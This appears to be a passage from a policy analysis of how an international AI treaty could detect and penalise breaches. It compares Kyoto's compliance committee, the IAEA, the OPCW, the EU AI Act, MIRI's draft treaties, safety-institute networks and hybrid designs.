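The Board's routine notices about excess imports are better matched to the problem, because they stop the trade that caused it. An AI treaty could match penalties to breaches in the same way. For example, cutting off chip exports would be a sensible response if a country had bought too many chips, but a strange one if it had filed an incident report late.

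### How Kyoto's elected experts suspended states

The Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee resembled the reference design but had the power to punish. The parties elected ten members to an advisory branch and ten to an enforcement branch, under rules drafted in UNFCCC (2005), a document from the UN's climate change body. Members served in their individual capacities. If the enforcement branch could not reach consensus, a decision needed three quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of the rest.

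Industrialised countries had emissions targets for 2008 to 2012 and could trade credits to meet them. To trade, a country needed reliable emissions accounts and a working registry of its credits. Teams of independent experts reviewed each country's reports and referred serious problems to the enforcement branch. The branch then heard the government, issued a preliminary finding, considered the government's reply and made a final decision. It could suspend a country from trading without asking the conference of the parties.

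It suspended six countries in this way between 2008 and 2011.

| Country | Suspended | Reinstated | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 | 7 months |
| Croatia | 26 November 2009 | 8 February 2012 | 26 months |
| Bulgaria | 28 June 2010 | 4 February 2011 | 7 months |
| Romania | 27 August 2011 | 13 July 2012 | 10½ months |
| Ukraine | 12 October 2011 | 9 March 2012 | 5 months |
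| Lithuania | 21 December 2011 | 24 October 2012 | 10 months |

The dates for Greece come from the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol* and UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008). Those for Bulgaria come from the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance procedure of Bulgaria under the Kyoto Protocol*. The other cases appear in UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012). UNFCCC lists 12 cases in all before the enforcement branch, two of them about Ukraine. By 2020, Manguiat had counted eight that involved non-compliance.

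Croatia resisted longest, arguing that an earlier decision by governments entitled it to more credits than the experts had allowed. The branch suspended Croatia three months after notifying it of the problem, according to UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* (2012). Croatia appealed to the conference of the parties, which did not finish considering the appeal at its 2010 meeting. The suspension stayed in force during the appeal. Croatia withdrew the appeal in August 2011, accepted the experts' figures that December, and regained its eligibility to trade six weeks later.

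Lithuania's case shows that governments could not simply wait out a suspension. In June 2012 Lithuania asked to be reinstated, but the branch found in July that a problem remained. Experts reviewed Lithuania's system over two days in September, and the branch reinstated the country in October.

The branch also varied its response. In August 2012 it found that Slovakia's accounting system had not worked fully. It required a plan to fix the system but let the country keep trading.

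Suspension affected companies as well as governments. Before the final decision on Bulgaria, *Kyoto suspension will disadvantage Bulgarian compliance companies* reported experts' predictions that Bulgarian firms would lose access to European carbon trading. The firms had not caused the faults in the government's accounts, but they had a strong reason to press the government to fix them. An AI treaty could use the same pressure by suspending a country's access to a shared system for approving models. Developers in that country would then want their government to satisfy the commission.

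Between 2008 and August 2012, the branch found seven countries in breach and suspended six of them, so q in the deterrence condition was about 0.86 for this kind of breach. Suspension needed little help from other governments, because countries traded through a system that the protocol had created. The branch also mostly judged compliance with accounting rules, which leaves less room for argument than the safety of an AI model.

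None of the six suspended countries was a great power. The United States never joined the protocol, and China had no target under it. The record therefore provides little evidence about whether an elected commission could suspend either of them.

The members also had trouble attending. In the year to October 2012, the enforcement branch lacked a quorum at four of its six meetings and had to collect the missing votes electronically. The committee blamed late withdrawals by members and complained that the UN did not pay everybody's travel costs. The committee's core budget for 2012 and 2013 was about €741,000.

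### What happened to the emissions targets

The branch's most severe penalty was for missing an emissions target. A country had 100 days after the final review to buy enough credits. If it still fell short, it had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, so a country that missed by 10 million tonnes would owe 13 million. It would also lose the right to sell credits, but it would not be fined.

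No country incurred this penalty in the first period. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that nine of the 36 countries that took part fully emitted more than they had committed to, but all 36 complied once trading was counted. This might show that the penalty worked, or that credits were cheap and the targets fairly easy for most countries.

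The penalty was weak because a country could avoid it by refusing a target for the next period. Japan and Russia refused one, though neither had a shortfall to carry over. The amendment that created the second period took legal effect only on 31 December 2020, the period's last day.

Liechtenstein was the last country to come before the branch. In February 2025 the branch confirmed that Liechtenstein had broken the rules for the second period. Liechtenstein then cancelled the equivalent of 1,558,777 credits, and the branch closed the case that September, more than four years after the period had ended (UNFCCC, *Decision on resolution of the question of implementation with respect to Liechtenstein*, 2025). Such a delay would matter far more for an AI model than for a debt that a country could settle in credits.

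The Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee has finished its work and plans no more meetings, according to UN Climate Change's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025). Governments gave the Paris Agreement's committee no power to punish. C2ES, an American climate policy group, writes that this committee found 208 parties had missed mandatory procedural duties in 2025, but the number must refer to cases, since the agreement has fewer than 200 parties. About 59 cases were still pending in August 2026.

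### Canada's withdrawal

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they were projected to be 21% above it. In December 2011 it gave notice that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol. According to *Canada out of Kyoto* in Maclean's, environment minister Peter Kent said this formalised what the government had been saying since 2006, that it would not implement the protocol.

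Canada remained a party for another year, so the advisory branch wrote to offer help. Canada's ambassador replied in April 2012 that he saw "little value in further engagement", because the country would have left by the time anyone assessed its compliance. The branch published the letters and closed the matter. Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the target period ended. JURIST's *Canada court finds decision to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol legal* (2012) reports that a Canadian court ruled in July 2012 that the cabinet did not need Parliament's approval to withdraw.

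The Kyoto Protocol had no financial penalties, although DW's *Quitting Kyoto* put the penalties that Canada wanted to avoid at $13.6 billion. Physics Today's *Canada to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol* (2011), citing the BBC, describes the same sum as the cost of meeting Canada's obligations, which seems more likely to be right.

Canada missed its target by a wide margin but followed the rules on withdrawal. The right to leave therefore limits S, because a government will not accept a penalty that costs more than leaving the treaty. If leaving would cost a state five times its gain from a breach, a threatened penalty of 12.5 times the gain deters no more than a penalty of five times the gain. With p at 0.8, at least a quarter of findings would then have to bring a penalty to deter the breach.

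### From a state's breach to a company's fine

Companies would not be parties to the treaty, so a government would have to use national law to enforce a finding that a developer had skipped a required safety test. If no law let the government order the test or fine the developer, the finding might have no practical effect until parliament passed one.

The European Union already has the power to fine developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules against companies that provide general-purpose models, including American and Chinese companies that offer them in the EU. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce serious risks, and restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market. A company that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or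 €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to be heard first and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

The powers were only four months old in early December, and a fine that soon would be unusual. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, the European Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later.

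A 3% fine may also be too small. A developer with an illustrative turnover of $40 billion a year could be fined up to $1.2 billion. If the regulator catches 80% of breaches and fines half of the companies it catches, the expected fine is at most $480 million. If skipping a test let the developer release a model three months early and raised that quarter's profit by even 5% of its $10 billion average quarterly revenue, or $500 million, skipping the test would pay. The power to withdraw the model would be a greater deterrent, as long as the developer believed the Commission would use it.

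Fines on foreign companies can also cause disputes between governments. When the EU fined Google almost €3 billion in an antitrust case in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation. Such threats could reduce q. A treaty might help by obliging the United States to accept penalties it had agreed to in advance.

The AI Act also combines an expert body with an enforcer. Its panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission a formal alert about a model that may pose a serious risk, and the European Commission decides whether to act. A treaty commission's findings could work similarly. Each country that joined the treaty would give a national regulator the power to fine developers, and a finding would oblige that regulator to open a case within, say, 14 days. The country's own courts would still hear the developer's appeal.

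Such a regulator would probably fine a developer more readily when its government did not rely on the company. A government that used the developer's models for defence, or had encouraged the breach, might open the case on time and then let it stall. The commission could ask what had happened and publish a second finding, but it would then be back in the same position as the Human Rights Committee.

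### Could the commission order a pause?

A part-time commission could probably decide on an emergency pause within days if some members were always on duty. The Kyoto enforcement branch took eight decisions by electronic means alone in the year to October 2012. But its ordinary procedure was much slower. It received the Slovak case on 8 May 2012, decided on 1 June to proceed, and made its final decision on 17 August, 101 days after the case arrived.

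For AI, three members on duty from different regions could examine the first evidence and order a pause within 48 hours. The order might lapse after 14 days unless ten of the 18 members confirmed it in a remote vote. The treaty would have to make the order binding, and each party would need a law that let its regulator shut down a training run or a model immediately.

Members would often have to act on weak evidence. Suppose a 14-day pause would cost a developer $300 million, while the accident it might prevent would cause $15 billion of damage. A pause would be worthwhile on average whenever the chance of an accident was above 2%. If every case were just above that threshold, about 49 in 50 pauses would prove unnecessary. Developers would complain, and governments might stop taking pause orders seriously. A fund to compensate developers for mistaken pauses would make the orders easier to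 accept, but it would need a source of money.

An international order can also fail even when it arrives in time. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, the next day. The court issued its order within about 24 hours, and the US government passed it on to the governor of Arizona, but the state executed LaGrand anyway. Two years later the court ruled that such orders are binding and that the United States had broken this one. The federal government had argued that it had little power over Arizona's decision. A government might similarly say that it lacked the power to stop a private company's training run.

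A developer would be more likely to obey its own government, as Anthropic did in June, than the commission. If the commission wrote to a developer without a government's backing, the developer might still pause to protect its reputation, but its customers could sue it for cutting them off. National law could protect developers that complied with the commission's requests, even non-binding ones.

The hardest case would be a pause that the host government didn't want. If that government believed its rival was about to overtake it, it might refuse to pass on the order, and the duty members could only tell the other parties. A pause would also do little once a developer had released a model's weights.

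### Leaving the treaty

A government that expects a penalty, or a pause it can't accept, may leave the treaty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how a treaty should deal with this. He assumes that NATO's members and China agree to cap the computing power used to train a model, but have no technical means of stopping each other from exceeding the cap. In that case, he expects a state's main reason to comply to be the damage a breach would do to its reputation.

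Finke would let a state withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it, such as a country outside the treaty acquiring enough chips to catch up with the leading parties. The fastest recent construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, so a party that left on that notice could still stay ahead. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study he cites of 86 agreements.

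But a state could also use those four months to escape a finding. If it gave notice on the day a case against it began, and the commission took as long to reach a finding as Kyoto's enforcement branch did in Slovakia's case, the state would leave the treaty about three weeks after the finding. Meanwhile, it could build data centres, collect training data and prepare a training run to start the day after the treaty ceased to bind it.

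The treaty could keep a state answerable after withdrawal for what it did as a party, as the International Criminal Court's statute does. The Philippines left the court in 2019, but in March 2025 the Philippine authorities arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte and handed him over to face charges over killings committed while the country was a member. The handover depended on a later government's willingness to cooperate, so an AI commission might also have to wait for a change of government.

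Negotiators could leave out the right to withdraw. Under the general law of treaties, a state then usually has a right to leave only if the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies one. Finke would prefer this if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. A government determined to leave could still do so. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and went on to build nuclear weapons, though other states still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid.

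The United States has also left a treaty that restricted a technology it wanted. In 2002 it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, after President George W. Bush argued that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and hostile states. It used a clause that allowed withdrawal in response to extraordinary events. A government could easily describe a rival's progress in AI in similar terms.

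A treaty can discourage states from leaving by limiting trade with outsiders. The Montreal Protocol bars its parties from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that have not joined, so a country that left would lose access to most of the market. Parties to an AI treaty could refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to countries outside it. This would matter a great deal to most states but less to the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, although they rely on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. China has been building its own chip industry, which would gradually weaken the threat.

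A fixed term might reduce the temptation to leave early. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the cap on computing power. If the parties could not agree on those conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it expire. A government that disliked the cap might then wait instead of withdrawing. But developers who expected the agreement to expire would stockpile chips and prepare larger training runs, which would make the overseer's work harder in the final year.

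## The alternatives: agencies, councils of states, national institutes and existing bodies

A government that finds the reference design too weak can choose from several other kinds of overseer. Under any of them, someone has to gather evidence, decide whether a state broke the treaty, and impose consequences. The alternatives differ mainly in how early in that sequence governments get to vote.

### Inspection agencies

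At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), employees gather the evidence and governments decide what to do about it. Inspectors measure nuclear material, check seals and cameras, and report to the director general, who takes serious problems to the Board of Governors. The Board's 35 member governments vote on whether the inspected state has complied. The Board can then refer the case to the UN Security Council.

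The agency's dispute with Iran shows how much depends on those votes. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material at undeclared sites, according to the Persian text of an IAEA report published by Tabnak (2026). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June. In September its director general, Rafael Grossi, agreed new inspection procedures with Iran in Cairo.

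Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the Board voted to demand that Iran account for its uranium "without delay". Radio Farda's Persian report (2025) gave the result as 19 in favour and three against, with 12 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted no. All these governments had received the same report from the agency, so they were probably disagreeing about politics more than about the evidence.

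The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, 15 months after its finding. It was the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's deputy foreign minister had just ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, according to the Arabic daily Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

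Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The International Atomic Energy Agency has lost track of that stockpile. It has reported that it cannot rule out that Iran diverted the material, though it has not accused Iran of building a bomb. A rival government would want an AI inspector to be equally unwilling to give clearance without evidence. But the agency's inspectors have not got into the damaged sites, despite its candid reporting.

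The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a similar structure. All 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention meet in its conference, 41 governments sit on its Executive Council, and a director-general runs the Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors. The convention lets any party demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on another party's territory, though none appears ever to have done so. The inspection would go ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council voted within 12 hours to stop it, so a suspected state would need 31 of the 41 votes to keep the inspectors out.

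Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but Syria had not declared everything, and chemical attacks continued. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several of them. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the team's mandate. In June 2018 the OPCW's conference voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers. Its investigators reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. A year later the conference voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

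The penalty was mild and came four years after the attacks. But the investigators could name the Syrian air force without first winning a vote on the case, and Russia could not veto their work.

The best argument for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is that it would have full-time inspectors with a right of entry. The main objection is that this right might not extend to the United States and China, the two countries the agency would most need to inspect. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty doesn't require the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France to accept the inspections it imposes on its other members. All five have let the IAEA into some civilian sites, but they choose which sites to offer. An AI treaty with the same exemption would leave most of the world's frontier developers free to refuse inspection.

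The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent, since it binds the United States and China on the same terms as other parties. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of the last declared American stockpile in 2023. But by then the United States had little military use for those weapons, whereas it wants to lead the world in AI. Congress implemented the convention through a 1998 law, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for making private companies comply with a treaty. That law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and Congress would probably want the same exception for data centres.

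### A council of states: two drafts from one institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, published two draft treaties in 2025. Both put governments in charge, with a technical body to carry out inspections, but they divide power among governments in almost opposite ways.

The rules in both drafts are much stricter than any the reference design would have to apply. They ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train V3. The 100,000-chip data centre in the earlier example could finish such a run in about seven hours, before any visiting inspector arrived, so the drafts rely on permanent monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

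The first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters admit they are not well versed in international law. The draft proposes an agency with a 15-member Executive Council, in which the five permanent members of the Security Council have seats but no vetoes. A majority can approve a challenge inspection, so eight governments could send inspectors into an American data centre even if all five permanent members objected.

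Two months later, Scher and colleagues at the same institute replaced this with a coalition whose Executive Council has two members, the United States and China, which could admit others. The council needs consensus for all its proactive decisions, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent Security Council members and ten elected governments | The United States and China at first |
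| Role of other parties | Annual conference with one vote each | Review conference every three years |
| Challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | May start if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Amendments | No party may object | Consensus of the council |
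| Who pays | All parties | Council members |

Scher and colleagues want the council to reflect where power over AI lies, and they expect a small group to change the rules faster. The drawback is that the United States would have to consent to a challenge inspection of an American site and to a finding that it had broken the agreement.

They make up for this with mutual inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would be on site before any training run above 10²² operations, and either side could withhold approval. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned, and each government would keep its own intelligence effort. Washington could therefore ask its own inspector about a Chinese data centre instead of trusting an international official's word. Between the two powers, this may be the most convincing answer to the clearance problem in any of the proposals.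 But countries such as Kenya and Brazil would have no inspector and no vote if the two powers struck a bargain at everyone else's expense.

Speed is another strength of both drafts. A state would have five days to answer a concern and 24 hours to open a suspected site, whereas the chemical convention allows up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change a training threshold for up to 30 days without waiting for the council.

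The two drafts have nearly identical enforcement provisions. After finding a violation, the council could demand extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state could also take such action without the council's approval if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, even in a country that had never joined the treaty or had left it.

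Outside emergencies, the state would have to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council before attacking. It would have to publish its reasons, keep harm to civilians low and stop once the threat was gone. The council would then review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. In the November version, that review would mean little if the United States or China had launched the attack, because either could block a decision against itself.

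Scher and colleagues defend the clause by arguing that states may use force anyway, and that a clear warning deters better than a vague one. International law does not support the clause, at least for countries outside the agreement. The UN Charter prevails over other treaties and recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and few lawyers would count training a model as an armed attack.

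They also cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but those strikes ended the inspections. Likewise, after the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, UN weapons inspectors stayed out of the country for nearly four years. A strike on a data centre might destroy the chips, but a government that saw it coming could first copy the model's weights to another site, leaving the attackers knowing less about the model than before.

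The main objection to both drafts is that the leading powers would have to stop developing frontier AI, possibly for decades. MIRI accepts that political will is lacking but argues in its *Summary* of the November draft that an alarming crisis could change this quickly. It suggests a gradual approach, in which Washington and Beijing would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking the AI hardware on its own territory. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. The AI incident channel that the two agreed to set up in September 2026 resembles part of that second stage, but the later stages would require far more of both governments.

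### A network of safety institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would leave technical decisions to national safety institutes. The institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it as methods improved. They would test every model above the threshold during development, with access to its inner workings, and could require the developer to submit a structured argument that the model was safe. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the states parties would have to ensure that the developer paused. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management.

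The best argument for relying on national institutes is that they already do some of this work. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. A treaty could start with their staff and methods instead of waiting for a new organisation to recruit.

Scholefield and colleagues want the network to have authority to order a pause, but they do not specify how its members would decide. The voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose ten institutes test the same model, and each has an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 5% chance of judging a safe one dangerous. If any institute could order a pause alone, a safe model would have a 40% chance of being paused (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If all ten had to agree, they would stop only 11% of dangerous models (0.8¹⁰). If six were enough, they would stop about 97% of dangerous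 models and almost no safe ones.

That last result assumes that ten institutes can test the model and that their mistakes are independent. But the most sensitive tests may require a security clearance from the developer's own country, so Scholefield and colleagues expect institutes to recognise one another's results. The American institute would then do the deepest tests on American models, and the Chinese institute on Chinese ones. Each model's assessment could therefore depend on one institute instead of ten, and that institute would answer to the developer's government.

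China also has no obvious single counterpart. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found that five Chinese institutions share the functions of a safety institute. China was not among the ten founding members of the international network of institutes in 2024.

A second objection concerns the tests. The British institute warned in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It might answer questions about biology without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. A developer ordered to pause on such evidence could reasonably complain, and would take the complaint to its own government first.

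Enforcement would stay with that government. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that inspectors from an international institution might arouse less suspicion when visiting data centres than inspectors from a rival state, so even this plan may need an agency.

### Bodies that already exist

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. Using an existing body could avoid such a delay.

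The Security Council has the strongest powers. It can meet within hours, authorise force and create its own inspectors, as it did for Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. But the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves.

Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran arranged for the veto to help restore UN sanctions instead of blocking them. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so Iran did not lose all its trading partners.

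For AI, the Council could resolve in advance that chip sanctions would follow an expert finding unless it voted to stop them. But Washington and Beijing would both have to let that resolution pass, knowing it could apply to them.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which Singapore's foreign minister suggested as a model for technical standards, already has a body similar to the reference design. Governments elect the 12 part-time members of its Radio Regulations Board, who serve as "custodians of an international public trust" instead of representing their countries. The Board considers disputes over radio frequencies and satellites. In 2024 it called on Russia to stop interference with European satellites. It has also sided with Iran against Starlink, the American satellite internet service, which was operating there without permission, but Iranians went on using the service.

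The ITU is a natural place to agree on common test formats or incident reports, and both leading AI powers belong to it. But most of its technical standards are voluntary, and governments revise its binding radio rules only every three or four years. It also has no inspectors to examine a model.

Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention report on how they apply it, and their conference can interpret the text, exchange information and help settle disputes, but no one inspects the parties or imposes penalties. The convention excludes national defence and most research and development on systems not yet available for use. The research exclusion does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights, so the convention might apply to some of the 2026 incidents, but probably not to a training run without incident. The United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified, and China has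 not signed.

China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Beijing proposed it a year earlier and emphasised sharing technology, closing the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinating rules, but did not stress inspection. Those aims may attract governments that want access to AI more than they want to police it. Because the organisation was China's idea, Beijing would find it hard to dismiss as a Western project, but Washington is unlikely to let it judge American developers.

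### Combining the designs

A treaty could give each job to the kind of body that does it best. Professional inspectors would gather the evidence, an elected commission would decide what it proved, and a council of states would decide on penalties. The Kyoto Protocol's compliance system came close to this, although its elected experts imposed the penalties themselves.

CIGI's framework convention likewise provides for a council, a commission and an agency. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the proposal, only an international joint laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed. Neither level is numerical, so someone would have to judge whether a model exceeded it. An elected commission would suit that job better than a council, because governments on a council would be tempted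 to call their own developers' models tolerable and their rivals' unacceptable.

A hybrid might respond faster than the reference design to the undeclared 29-day training run described earlier. A rival government reports its suspicions on day 8. The agency's inspectors enter the data centre on day 10 and report on day 14. On day 16 the commission makes a provisional finding in a remote vote. Unless the council votes to prevent it, chip exports to the host country stop on day 18, with 11 days of the run left. Under the reference design, the commission was still waiting for its first answer on day 18.

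Whether the exports stop would depend on the council's voting rule. The table shows how many members could block a decision under different rules, assuming every member votes.

| Decision | Votes that could block it |
|---|---|
| Any council decision in MIRI's November 2025 draft | 1 of 2 |
| Security Council sanctions on a permanent member | 1 of 15, the member's own |
| Council penalty in MIRI's September 2025 draft | 8 of 15 |
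| IAEA Board finding of non-compliance | 18 of 35 |
| OPCW challenge inspection | 31 of 41 |

If a hybrid applied the OPCW's three-quarters rule to penalties, a council of 15 could cancel a penalty only with 12 votes, so the United States would need 11 other governments to vote with it. This would raise the chance that a finding leads to a penalty, which was the weakest part of the reference design's deterrence.

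A hybrid would also give Washington and Beijing the most to object to, because they would have to admit inspectors, accept the judgment of experts they did not choose and face penalties they could not veto. It would have more ways to fail, too. If each of the three bodies does its job properly in 90% of cases, all three do so in only about 73%.

The mutual inspections in MIRI's November draft might make a hybrid easier to accept. Each inspection team would include an American and a Chinese member. When they agreed about what had happened in a data centre, the commission could usually adopt their account. The commission would be most useful when they disagreed, or when both preferred to ignore a risk to other countries. The United States and China would still have to accept losing some of those cases.

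### The alternatives compared

These ratings are judgments about a case against an American or Chinese developer, which would be the hardest kind for any overseer. "Acceptability" means acceptability to the American and Chinese governments.

| Design | Independence | Expertise | Access | Enforcement | Speed | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference design | Medium: no instructions, but renewable terms | Medium: members can judge tests but not run them | Low: documents only | Low: published findings only | Low: sessions may be months apart | Medium: few powers, but no guaranteed seats |
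| Inspection agency | Medium: professional staff, but governments vote on breaches | High: full-time inspectors | High: right of entry, though a state can defy it | Low: severe penalties need the Security Council | Medium: quick visits, slow votes | Low: foreign inspectors without a veto over them |
| Council of states (MIRI's November draft) | Low: members follow instructions | High: permanent technical body | High: both powers' inspectors on site | Low: each power can block the council, which leaves unilateral force | High: deadlines of hours or days | Low: vetoes for both, but a halt to frontier training |
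| Network of safety institutes | Low: institutes answer to governments | High: experienced testers, though in few countries | Medium: deep at home, limited abroad | Low: the developer's government must order the pause | High: testing during development | Medium: each power tests its own models |
| Existing bodies | Low: governments make most decisions | Low: no permanent team of AI testers | Low: no AI inspectors | Low: vetoes in the Security Council, weak powers elsewhere | Medium: the Security Council is fast, conferences are slow | High: familiar bodies that cannot compel either power |
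| Hybrid | High: experts establish the facts before governments vote | High: inspectors and specialist members | High: right of entry | Medium: penalties apply unless the council cancels them | Medium: three bodies act in turn | Low: no veto over inspections, findings or penalties |

The hybrid rates best overall, but the two governments that matter most would be among the least likely to accept it. A different voting rule could not remove that conflict, because any government that joins gives up control over access and enforcement.

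The ratings could change after a treaty takes effect. The OPCW began without a team to identify attackers and gained one 21 years later, over Russia's objections, because its conference could extend the organization's work by a two-thirds vote. An AI commission that started with only the power to ask questions might gain inspectors in the same way after a serious incident. American and Chinese negotiators also know this history, so they might insist that any new power require their consent.
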